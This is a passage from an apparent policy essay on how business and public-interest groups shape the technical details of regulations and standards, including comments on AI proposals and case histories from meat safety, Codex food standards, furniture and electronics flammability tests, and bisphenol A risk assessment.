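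Devin Judge-Lord objects in *Policy Influence* that form letters and technical comments are often parts of one effort. At the Sierra Club, an environmental group, lawyers write long comments and a digital team organises letters, which may help the lawyers by showing how many people care. Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions and checked, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted. Judge-Lord found little evidence that a mass campaign directly increased a coalition's success. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups had run a campaign, and coalitions with more legislators' support won more often. Public-interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns, but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

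Campaigns may still work better than these results suggest. If groups campaign hardest when they expect to lose, campaigns will look useless even if each one helps a little. But Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that the organisations behind campaigns concentrate on a small share of policies, so few technical details get a campaign at all.

European research on larger political fights found, by contrast, that business got its way less often than citizen groups did. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), compared the wishes of more than 1,000 companies and interest groups with the outcomes of 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Business was usually defending existing law, while the Commission and the European Parliament wanted more regulation. It did better when interest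 groups disagreed less and when the Parliament had less say.

These findings need not contradict Yackee and Yackee, who studied routine rules rather than laws that a parliament debates in public. The measures also differ, because a company that opposes a new law but gets the law's cost halved may count as a loser in the European study. American policy historians' accounts show a similar split between large and small decisions. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), the groups that historians credit with significant policy changes are often public advocacy groups, although businesses and trade associations are much more numerous.

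A comparison within the same system, between rules that drew little public attention and rules that drew a lot, would be more convincing. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, partly does this. On rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded much less often. However, the paper measures salience by economic impact, and few voters may have heard of a costly rule, so it can't settle whether public attention weakens business influence over details.

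A public-interest group may have more influence if it comments jointly with organisations unlike itself. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies are especially likely to change their rules in response to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. This may be because public-interest groups need help from business to win a technical point, or because proposals that appeal to many kinds of organisation are simply better.

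### Who gets changes into ISO and IEC standards

Private standards bodies publish much less of their work than American agencies do, so researchers have to ask the participants. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about international standards. European manufacturers reported more success than American ones in getting the changes they wanted into ISO and IEC product standards.

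Büthe and Mattli attribute the difference to domestic institutions. Each country has one member in ISO and one in the IEC. In Germany or Britain, a single national body writes standards, passes on news of international projects and presents an agreed national position. A company that persuades this body gains the support of the country's delegation and its vote. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, many of them rivals, and the American National Standards Institute coordinates them only loosely. American companies often found out about a project late or disagreed about who should speak for them.

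Learning of a project early matters because the first meetings settle its scope, its definitions and often its first draft. A delegate who arrives a year later has to persuade the others to reopen a compromise that some of their companies may already have begun to design products around.

The survey on accounting standards supports this explanation. In accounting, the United States has one dominant standard-setter, whose methods fit those of the international board, and American companies had an advantage over German and French ones. Better lobbying by European companies would not easily explain both results.

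Büthe and Mattli surveyed only companies, so their figures show which companies succeed but not whether companies have more influence than consumers. The companies also judged their own success, and some probably took credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Still, a consumer group with no seat on the national committee is likely to face a worse version of the American manufacturer's problem, because it learns of the project late and has no national delegation to speak for it.

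### Influence that leaves no trace in the comments

Early information matters in government rule-making too, so any study that starts with the proposed rule can miss influence. Suppose officials would have proposed 100 test attempts, but companies persuade them to propose 20. If the final rule also requires 20, the usual method records no change and therefore no influence. If a consumer group gets the number raised to 25, the method records a victory for the public.

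*Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, looked for this early influence by counting contacts between outsiders and the EPA before the agency published its proposals on toxic air pollution. Industry had more than a hundred times as many contacts as public-interest groups. These contacts don't prove influence, since the EPA needed facts about factories that only their owners had. But studies that compare the proposal with the final rule leave out this earlier stage, when industry was almost the only outside group involved.

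Rules that an agency never proposes leave even less evidence. If developers persuade an agency to drop a plan for compulsory testing before proposing it, there will be no comments to count. Studies of comments will therefore tend to understate the power of any group that can keep an issue off the agenda. They may also understate the public's influence, because an agency that expects a public outcry may never propose the weak rule that companies want.

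Another difficulty is that success can come from either power or better information. An agency might accept a company's request because it fears a lawsuit or because the company's engineers have shown that the proposed test doesn't work, and the equation can't distinguish between the two. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. According to Fan and Yao, Libgober and Rashin found that most of the comments they read on major financial rules were purely informational and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. This makes information the more likely explanation for much of what business wins in comments, though an agency knows a large bank can sue even if its comment doesn't mention it. Accurate information can also be one-sided. If only companies can afford to measure what a test costs, the agency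 will know much more about those costs than about the harm the test would prevent.

### Comments on AI proposals

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, where the counts depend heavily on which commenters they include. In the largest consultation so far, the White House asked in February 2025 what the US AI Action Plan should contain, and it later published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the responses by type of sender. A second study, by Tran and colleagues, covers 40 requests and proposals on AI from ten US federal agencies. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines AI consultations in three countries, including Australia.

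| Consultation | Comments | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan (Carvão and colleagues) | 10,068 | 16 from large technology companies, 249 from other technology companies and investors, 9,318 from everyone else; 485 discarded as off-topic or too vague |
| 40 US requests and proposals on AI (Tran and colleagues) | 13,698, of which 2,664 analysed | Business was the largest group among those analysed, with 709 |
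| Australian consultation on AI (*Lost in Translation*) | About 450 | 161 from individuals, 106 from firms, 66 from universities, think tanks and other research bodies |

Technology companies and their investors sent fewer than 3% of the Action Plan responses that Carvão and colleagues kept. But the study's remaining category, "civil society", includes private individuals, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, so it greatly overstates the number of comments from public-interest groups. Businesses are the largest group in the second study mainly because Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of them from individuals. Including or excluding short comments is defensible, depending on the purpose. They are needed to measure how many people were worried about AI, but a single paragraph of protest gives little help to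 an official drafting a test protocol.

The plan seems to have followed the minority. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the responses with those in the finished plan. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. This does not show that the companies' comments shaped the plan, because an executive order had set its direction before anybody commented. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, said the plan was meant to sustain American dominance in AI and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". A government that already agreed with the companies could have written much the same plan without reading the responses.

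The companies also wanted different things. According to Carvão and colleagues, IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits. Anthropic wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence of them. A study that scored "business" as one side would average these requests and miss the disagreement that matters most for testing.

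Tran and colleagues also asked whether companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, which Wagner calls information capture. Among comments of equal length, those from civil society groups contained about 2.3 times as many citations as those from business, and those from universities 2.4 times as many. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that comments alone produce information capture. Spangher and colleagues, however, think their data confirm Wagner's theory. They found that industry comments on American rules of all kinds concentrate on costs, and law firms' comments on legal objections. Agencies have to answer such arguments, which gives the people who make them an advantage.

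Neither result settles the matter. Wagner's concern was partly about volume, which a comparison at equal length leaves out. A company can also fill a comment with its own test results and cite nothing. The figures on economic and legal arguments show how industry argues but not how often it wins. Researchers cannot yet measure that for AI in the usual way, because many of the 40 requests and proposals have not led to a regulation whose text can be compared with the comments.

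The public's interest seems to fall as the subject becomes more specialised. When NITRD asked for comments on a plan for federal AI research, also in 2025, it published 333 responses, about a thirtieth of the number for the Action Plan. Part of the drop may have come from people who saw no need to write twice, since officials had promised to consider the earlier responses again.

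## Case histories from food safety

The history of food safety can help show whether a strict requirement survives once the public has lost interest. Studies of public comments usually can't, because they stop at the final rule. American limits on bacteria in meat date from an outbreak in 1993, and officials and consumer groups were still arguing about the tests in 2026.

### An outbreak and a ban

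Between November 1992 and February 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain infected people in four western states with E. coli O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium. *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during the investigation, reported more than 500 laboratory-confirmed infections and four deaths. All four who died were children. A later CDC podcast, *Defining Moments in MMWR History*, put the number of people who fell ill at more than 700.

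In 1994, inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) still checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which can't reveal bacteria. That year FSIS declared E. coli O157:H7 an adulterant in raw ground beef, which made it illegal to sell any that contained a detectable amount, and began testing samples from plants and shops. Industry groups sued, but a federal court in Texas refused to stop the tests, and the ban is still in force.

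Voters can easily understand such a ban, but its strictness depends on the test. In the late 1990s the service began to analyse 325 grams of each beef sample instead of 25. If beef contains on average one bacterium per 325 grams, a 25-gram portion has about a 7% chance of containing any and a 325-gram portion about a 63% chance. The service made the ban much stricter without changing its wording. It did so years after the outbreak was no longer front-page news, so technical details don't always drift towards what the industry wants.

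Scientists had already identified the Jack in the Box strain in 1982, in an outbreak that they also traced to hamburgers. doc.surf, a copy of Wikipedia, reports 22 documented American outbreaks before Jack in the Box, with 35 deaths in all, and none of them led to a ban. People seldom write histories of outbreaks that changed nothing, so anyone who reads only the famous cases will overestimate how often a disaster leads to reform. A fair estimate would need a list of all outbreaks above a certain size and a record of what regulators did after each.

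Even that list would leave out harm that nobody noticed. The CDC thought that three of the four states might have missed the outbreak if investigators in Washington State had not linked the cases to one restaurant chain. Laboratories around Las Vegas weren't using the culture medium that reveals the strain. Without the link to the chain, there would have been scattered cases of sick children and no focusing event.

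### What the 1996 rule measured

FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) was a larger reform, covering all the meat and poultry plants the service inspects. Under HACCP, each plant writes its own safety plan. The plant lists the points at which contamination could enter or grow, chooses steps to control it, such as a hot-water wash or rapid chilling, and sets a limit for each step. Its staff check that the limits are met, correct failures and keep records for inspectors. An AI developer's safety framework works in a similar way.

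The outbreak angered the public and made reform urgent, but specialists already had a plan based on an older method, HACCP. The National Academy of Sciences had published studies during the previous decade that pointed to a need for fundamental change, and both businesses and consumer groups widely endorsed HACCP in their comments.

People disagreed much more about the tests. The service published its proposal in February 1995 and had received more than 6,800 comments by late August. It also held three scientific conferences, six meetings on disputed issues and a public hearing, where several people described their own experience of foodborne illness.

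| Subject | Proposal (1995) | Final rule (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Every plant writes and follows one | Essentially unchanged |
| Tests by plants | Salmonella, one sample per species per day | Generic E. coli, at slaughter plants, with more samples where output is larger |
| Salmonella limit | The national average; plants test | The national average; the government tests |
| Antimicrobial treatment | At least one at every slaughter plant | Dropped |
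| Carcass cooling | Fixed rates for red meat | Dropped |

Many commenters opposed the daily Salmonella tests, but an expert panel had recommended the change to generic E. coli, so it may not have been a victory for industry. Most E. coli is harmless, but it signals contamination with faeces and is common enough to count, so a plant can notice quickly when something goes wrong. Large plants also had to test more than under the proposal. Chicken plants had to take one sample for every 22,000 birds, so a plant that killed 220,000 a day took ten samples instead of one. However, the benchmarks for these tests were not binding, and the service derived them from what most plants already achieved.

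Companies had a clearer success with the two measures that the service dropped, a compulsory antimicrobial treatment and fixed cooling rates. Commenters argued that these contradicted the idea that each plant should design its own controls, and the service agreed.

The Salmonella limit was binding. It allowed 7.5% of ground beef samples to contain the bacterium but 49.9% of ground turkey samples, because about half of all ground turkey contained it. The service thus based the limits on what the industry was already doing rather than on what would keep people healthy, although it expected to revise them as it collected more data.

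A plant's result also depended on luck. Inspectors took 53 samples of ground beef in each round, and the plant passed if no more than five contained Salmonella. If the samples are independent, a plant exactly at the 7.5% limit passes about 80% of the time, and a plant at twice the limit passes about one round in six. The service would withdraw its inspectors only after three failures in a row, which protected good plants from bad luck. But even a plant at twice the limit has only a 56% chance of failing its first three rounds, so the rule also let some bad plants stay open.

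Food Safety News cites a study that found 56% less Salmonella contamination on chicken carcasses in 2000 than in 1995, the year before the final rule. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the drop the rule caused.

### How a court weakened the Salmonella limit

Supreme Beef, a company in Texas, ground beef that it bought from other plants. The government found Salmonella in 47% of the company's samples in its first round of tests and 20.8% in the second. The company's own tests on matching samples found it in 7.5%, exactly the limit. In October 1999, after a third round went badly, the service prepared to withdraw its inspectors. Supreme Beef, which could not legally sell meat without inspection, sued.

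The company won. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge Higginbotham (2001) wrote for the appeals court that the law let the service act against meat that insanitary conditions in a plant might have "rendered injurious to health". The court read "rendered" to mean that the harm had to occur inside the plant. Supreme Beef argued that its Salmonella had arrived in the trimmings it bought. The service tested only the finished product, so it couldn't tell whether the plant had made the meat any worse. The court also noted that Salmonella, unlike E. coli O157:H7, was not an adulterant in itself, because normal cooking kills it.

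Supreme Beef had gone bankrupt by then, and the case might have lapsed if the company had dissolved. The National Meat Association, a trade group, asked to join the lawsuit to prevent this, and the court agreed. As Olson would have predicted, one company had enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit that helped every other grinder, and an association was ready to take over.

The University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP reported in *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) that USDA had lost the authority to close a plant for exceeding the Salmonella limit. The limit stayed the same, and USDA went on testing. According to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*, a plant that failed two rounds would now face an in-depth review of its safety systems.

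This only partly fits the prediction that details weaken when public attention fades. The judges gave legal reasons, and they might have ruled the same way in 1993. Attention could have mattered more in Congress, which had the power to change the law.

### Between outbreaks

A few people kept working on meat safety after most of the public had moved on. Parents whose children had fallen ill or died founded Safe Tables Our Priority in 1993. Barbara Kowalcyk, a statistician whose two-year-old son Kevin died of an E. coli infection in 2001, campaigned for a bill to restore the powers that USDA had lost in court, but Congress never passed it. She later helped found a research centre on foodborne illness and earned a doctorate in the field. Almost two decades after the 1996 rule was published, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2015) was still reviewing how it had worked.

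Bill Marler, a lawyer who had represented victims of the Jack in the Box outbreak, had more success. He paid a laboratory to test about 5,000 samples of ground beef from shops for other dangerous strains of E. coli, and in 2009 he petitioned the service to treat those strains like O157:H7. The service declared six more strains adulterants in September 2011. Another strain had killed about 50 people in Germany that summer, so publicity may have helped, but Marler had supplied the petition and the data long before. He had also built his career on food-poisoning lawsuits, and private rewards of this kind keep policy entrepreneurs working when an issue gets little public attention.

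Salmonella in poultry proved harder to regulate. In August 2024, after further petitions from consumer groups and victims, the service proposed to ban the sale of raw chicken and ground turkey that exceeded new limits. The limits depended on the type and amount of Salmonella, with a threshold of 10 colony-forming units (roughly, live bacteria) per gram, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. Plants would also have had to sample birds at two points on the line and send the results to the government. Paired samples can show how much contamination a plant adds or removes, which the tests at Supreme Beef could not.

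The service had also considered a limit for flocks arriving at the plant but dropped it before publishing the proposal, because research did not yet support a threshold and many small businesses said the burden would overwhelm them. Studies of comments on published proposals miss decisions made this early.

The proposal drew 7,089 comments, most from letter-writing campaigns and only 1,415 of them unique. The service withdrew it in April 2025. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the service said that comments had raised "several important issues", and listed legal authority, the limits themselves and the cost among the most discussed. NTD's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Rule to Limit Salmonella in Raw Poultry* reported that the National Chicken Council, a trade group, welcomed the withdrawal and called the plan "legally unsound". The result matched what the industry wanted, but the comment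 period had closed three days before a new president took office, and the new administration opposed much regulation anyway.

Afterwards, in a notice to interested groups, the service promised only to evaluate whether it should update its existing Salmonella standards (FSIS, 2025). In July 2026 USDA started a Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants. Plants can choose between two approaches, critical control points and biomapping, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). Biomapping means measuring bacteria at several stages of production to find where they increase or decrease.

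In 2024 the service had adopted one narrower limit, declaring Salmonella an adulterant in raw breaded and stuffed chicken at one colony-forming unit per gram, but it then postponed the testing. By June 2026 the argument over chicken included the laboratory methods. USDA had decided that some tests it had approved gave too many false positives, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, asked it to release the information behind this decision (Beach 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*). USDA may well be right about the tests, and a false positive can force a company to throw away safe food. But outsiders cannot check without the data, and few voters will hear about the dispute.

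### International food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the United Nations' food and health agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards. It has 189 members, each with one vote. Its standards are voluntary, but they gained legal weight in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work under agreements that refer to them. A national food rule based on a Codex standard is presumed to comply with trade law, much as a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with EU law. A country with stricter limits may have to defend them scientifically if an exporting country complains. Pereira argues in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* that the standards thus take away national regulators' discretion even though they are not binding.

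The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, but the Codex standard also allowed it, with a qualifier, for others. Peru challenged the EU rule at the WTO on that basis and won in 2002.

Companies take part in Codex both as observers and as members of government delegations. In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) counted who attended meetings of the Codex food labelling committee between 2016 and 2023.

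| Members of national delegations | Average per meeting | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries other than health | 128 | 59.8% |
| Industry | 34.4 | 16.1% |
| Health ministries | 29 | 13.5% |
| Civil society | 2 | 0.9% |

At an average Codex meeting, industry representatives filled at least half the seats in six countries' delegations. Observers cannot vote, but they can speak and circulate documents. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* reports that 140 official Codex observers represented industry and 13 represented public interests.

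Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds work on the harms of ultra-processed food, paid for the labelling study, but the counts come from Codex's own attendance records. The counts support the prediction that companies will fill more seats than consumer groups, but not that companies will get the decisions they want. The Codex Alimentarius Commission points out in *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* that government-chosen delegations make the final decisions. That is a fair reply to concerns about industry observers, but a weaker reply to concerns about company employees who sit in the delegations.

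Boatwright and colleagues also report that the committee's 2016 agenda listed a discussion of front-of-pack nutrition labels under "Other Business and Future Work". An international consumer group complained that many governments' nutrition specialists had not attended because nothing on the agenda mentioned nutrition.

### The ractopamine vote

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted an international limit for residues in meat, partly because it would make other countries' import bans easier to challenge, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. The EU had such a ban and opposed the limit. China, India and Russia also opposed it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012).

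By 2010 the draft was at the last step of the procedure, but Codex could not reach consensus. Its chair brought together 11 members and two observers, one from the animal medicines industry and one from Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011). They did not agree. In 2011 a proposal to hold a secret vote on the limits failed by 59 to 68 (Alemanno and Capodieci, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, 2012).

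A year later Codex did vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) reports votes of 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, 68 to 64 for putting the limits to a vote, and 69 to 67 for adopting them. If one government had switched from yes to no, the final vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

The American report attributed the opposition mainly to "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns". European governments gave different reasons. The Council of the European Union's draft statement, *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), cited scientific uncertainty about the drug's safety and widespread ethical concerns about animal welfare.

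Few members of the public followed the vote, and Alemanno and Capodieci observe that hardly anyone outside the livestock industry had heard of ractopamine. But Europeans had distrusted growth-promoting drugs in meat for decades, and the EU had responded with a general ban. Public concern therefore influenced this technical decision through governments, which had officials, votes, and an existing law to defend. The 67 votes do not reflect public concern alone, however, because a ban on imported meat also protects domestic farmers.

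Despite the opposition, Codex adopted the limits that its scientific advisers had recommended, which FAO (2012) lists as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Opponents delayed the standard for two years, and the EU kept its ban. They had fought over whether Codex should set a limit at all, so the vote is weak evidence about whether public concern can change how scientists calculate one.

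The opponents did much worse in 2023, when Codex considered zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle. The EU and China again objected, but the limits passed by 88 votes to 49, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023).

### Food dyes and self-declared safe ingredients

A recent American campaign against food additives offers more evidence on whether public concern changes how substances are tested or only which ones are banned. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval for the use of Red No. 3, a synthetic dye, in food, which consumer groups had petitioned for in 2022. A 1960 law forbids colour additives that cause cancer in animals, and researchers had found tumours in male rats decades earlier, so the decision did not involve a new kind of test. The FDA did not believe that the dye caused cancer in people the way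 it did in rats.

That April the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the FDA announced that they would work with companies to remove six more synthetic dyes from food by the end of 2026, mostly by voluntary agreement. They also said they would begin to withdraw approval for two rarely used dyes. These steps reduce the number of dyes in use but do not change the safety tests for the rest.

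Kennedy's plan for ingredients that companies declare safe themselves could have a deeper effect. Under a 1958 law, an ingredient does not need the FDA's approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe, and the FDA let companies make this judgement themselves without telling the agency. In March 2025 Kennedy directed the FDA to explore ending this practice. If companies had to notify the FDA, officials would see evidence they had never seen. But notification alone would not decide which studies a company must carry out, how long they should last or who counts as a qualified expert, so campaigners would have to win those points separately.

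## Case histories from chemicals regulation

As with self-declared food ingredients, much in chemicals regulation depends on which tests a company has to pass and who runs them. Companies have sometimes wanted the stricter test. Makers of flame retardants spent years defending one fire test for furniture and promoting another for televisions, because furniture and television manufacturers would need flame retardants to pass them.

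### A flame test for sofas

By 1980 California required the foam in upholstered furniture to pass Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), a test in which a tester held a small flame to bare foam for 12 seconds. Polyurethane foam burns easily, and although the bulletin didn't require any chemical, adding brominated or chlorinated flame retardants was a cheap way to pass. Many manufacturers sold the same treated furniture in other states to avoid making two versions.

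Animal studies linked some of these chemicals to cancer and to damage to the developing brain. Their benefit was doubtful because the fabric on a real sofa catches fire first, and by the time the foam ignites, the flames are much bigger than the test flame. *The Defeat of the Candle Flame Ignition Requirement* (Kirschner and Blum, 2009), an article in the trade magazine *Conformity*, reports that fire deaths had fallen about as fast in other states as in California. Arlene Blum, a chemist, was campaigning against the retardants at the time. The comparison is also weaker than it looks because many sofas in the other states contained the same chemicals.

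The three biggest makers of flame retardants formed Citizens for Fire Safety, according to Wilce, writing for the watchdog site PR Watch. The group described itself as a coalition that included fire professionals, doctors and community activists. The Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015) reported that its former head later said it had killed 58 of 60 bills around the country in five years. Most state bills fail anyway, so the claim probably exaggerates the group's effect. The Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants* reported that the group also paid $240,000 to a burn doctor who gave false testimony to California's senate in 2011. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, denied any part in the campaign, but an industry consultant contradicted it.

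The Chicago Tribune exposed the campaign in May 2012 in a series that, according to its Pulitzer Prize finalist citation, triggered state and national reform efforts. California's governor ordered a new test the following month. That test, TB 117-2013, uses a smouldering cigarette instead of an open flame. According to the testing company UL, manufacturers can pass by using a fabric that resists smouldering or by putting a barrier beneath the fabric. They may still add flame retardants but no longer need them to pass.

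The change then became national law with little help from the federal regulator. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had proposed its own furniture standard in 2008 but never finished it. The American Home Furnishings Alliance (AHFA), which represents furniture makers, wrote a bill to apply California's new test nationwide. The bill advanced in the House in 2017 and 2019 but stalled in the Senate both times, according to AHFA's *Regulatory Compliance* page. Office furniture makers also backed it, according to Woodworking Network's *Congress enacts national furniture flammability standard*. Congress passed it in December 2020 as part of a pandemic relief package. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2021) added the test to its regulations, and its notice *Standard for the Flammability of Residential Upholstered Furniture* (2021) withdrew the 2008 proposal.

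Public attention changed a test method in this case, although it is expected to affect bans and headline duties more. The problem, toxic chemicals in sofas and crib mattresses, was unusually easy to understand, and so was the remedy. The new test also remained in place after the publicity faded, contrary to the prediction that technical details revert. Furniture makers seem to be the main reason. They bought retardants but didn't sell them, and they preferred one national rule to a different one in each state. They also benefited from the law's exemption from the usual federal testing and certification requirements. The case therefore fits the prediction that the public needs a business ally to keep a technical gain.

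### A candle test for televisions

The plastic cases of televisions and computers offered the flame retardant industry another large market. In 2000 the US National Association of State Fire Marshals began to argue that these cases should resist a candle flame. According to Kirschner and Blum, the association shared an office address and some staff with a lobbyist for flame retardant makers. An IEC committee published a candle test in 2006, and three draft product standards then required products to pass it.

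Electronics companies had opposed the test. Their trade associations said there was hardly any evidence of candles setting fire to electronics, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission also judged the risk low. But representatives of the retardant industry joined national committees around the world, and the fire marshals reportedly threatened to run advertisements showing products burning. The electronics companies gave in and voted to include the test.

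Blum heard about the plan in November 2007. A month later she asked a committee member about health effects, and the member replied that 30 countries were already voting and that she could see the standard "in April after it passes". Michael Kirschner, an electronics consultant, was able to join the American committee because his firm belonged to the American National Standards Institute. Blum recruited scientists to write a 46-page paper on fire data, toxicity and recycling. Environmental groups tracked down the committee members in each country, and scientists, doctors and firefighters in 30 countries petitioned them. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group that lobbied against the test, recalls that Norway's representative was at first inclined to accept it.

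The campaigners had to fight one vote after another. After winning the first, they urged committees to reject two more IEC drafts and similar American and Canadian ones, and won those votes too, according to GoodElectronics' *Scientists, researchers, NGOs, DCA lead electronics industry to environmental victory*. By March 2013 Blum's organisation counted six victories since 2008, the latest over a European television standard that 11 countries opposed (Green Science Policy Institute, *Another unneeded “candle” standard defeated*, 2013). The candle test still existed as a voluntary specification, which the IEC (2011) had revised, so a committee could have made it compulsory later.

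The committees were skewed, as Olson would expect, and the draft followed the best-organised industry until outside campaigners arrived. The campaigners had two advantages that AI safety groups may lack. Electronics makers already disliked the test, and the health argument gave them a respectable reason to vote against it. The campaigners also wanted to stop a requirement, which is easier than adding one. Under IEC rules a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are negative, so eight of 30 countries can block it. A group that wants a new safety test in an AI standard has to persuade most of the committee, and its opponents can block the test under the same rule.

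### Which studies of bisphenol A count

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resin that lines many food cans. Small amounts pass into food, and the chemical weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. Scientists have argued for decades about whether such small doses are harmful.

*An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) counted 115 published animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 funded by governments, 94 reported significant effects. None of the 11 funded by industry did. If funding were unrelated to results, the chance that all 11 industry-funded studies would be among the 21 reporting no significant effects would be about one in two billion.

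The connection is therefore real, but we can't tell its cause from the count. Vom Saal and Hughes point out that many studies that found no effects used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen, and companies may have chosen tests that were unlikely to find anything. But university scientists may publish surprising results more readily than dull ones. Vom Saal was also a party to the dispute, since his laboratory had reported some of the effects.

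Regulators in the United States and Europe relied mainly on a few of these studies, which followed good laboratory practice (GLP), a set of rules on keeping records, caring for animals and maintaining equipment. In the 1970s investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private American laboratories, had falsified data. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the FDA issued the first GLP rules in 1978 to guard against such fraud. Few university scientists keep records the way GLP requires, so rules meant to prevent misconduct in commercial laboratories ended up favouring those laboratories' studies over academic ones.

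*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) objects that GLP does not require a sensitive test. Laboratory staff can record every step perfectly and still use animals that barely respond to oestrogen. Researchers can check for this with a positive control, in which they give some animals a substance known to have the effect. If those animals don't show the effect, the experiment can't detect it. One industry study used a strain of rat that responded to a synthetic oestrogen only at daily doses of at least 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill. AI evaluations need a similar check, because testers who can't get a model to use its known abilities won't find unknown ones either.

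Rochelle Tyl, who led several of the criticised studies, defended them in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies* (2009). She argues that regulators need large groups of animals, realistic oral doses and measurements with a proven link to harm. Her groups contained 28 or 30 animals of each sex, whereas a well-known study from vom Saal's laboratory, which reported enlarged prostates, used six or seven males per group. Other things being equal, a group four times as large halves the random error in its average. Two larger studies had failed to reproduce the prostate result. A guideline-compliant study funded by Japan's health ministry had also found no effects, a result that industry funding cannot easily explain.

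vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, replied that the chemical industry had paid for all of Tyl's BPA research, and that more than 200 government-funded studies now reported effects at low doses. Sample size and sensitivity are separate matters, so both sides had a point. A large study of insensitive animals can miss a real effect, and a small study of sensitive ones can report an effect that isn't there.

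Each expert panel's conclusions depended largely on which studies it admitted. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies* compares four reviews of bisphenol A that were done within a few years of each other and reached different conclusions from essentially the same available research. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set aside nearly 1,000 studies that did not follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). In later reviews, the FDA examined eight studies that reported harm at low doses and dismissed seven, according to *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*. Its reasons included unclear methods, fewer than three doses and fewer than ten replicates. These criteria are sensible, but university laboratories with small grants often fail to meet them.

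In 2012 American agencies tried to end the dispute over BPA by launching CLARITY, a programme that combined a traditional government study with academic research, but the dispute continued. Environmental Health News' *Exposed* reports complaints that BPA may have contaminated the control animals and that the government's statistical methods made effects too hard to detect.

Then EFSA changed its mind about which evidence mattered most. Its 2023 opinion, by Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, followed a protocol that the agency had fixed in advance and opened to public comment. The panel chose a study in which pregnant mice drank water containing BPA and their offspring had more Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. It calculated the new limit in three steps:

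1. It fitted a curve to the data and took a cautious estimate of the dose that raises the number of these cells by 40%, which was 530 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day.
2. It multiplied this by 0.0155, because mice and people process BPA differently, to get a human dose of 8.2 nanograms.
3. It divided by a safety margin of 50 and rounded the result to 0.2 nanograms. The margin would have been 25, but the panel thought that some other harm probably began at even lower doses.

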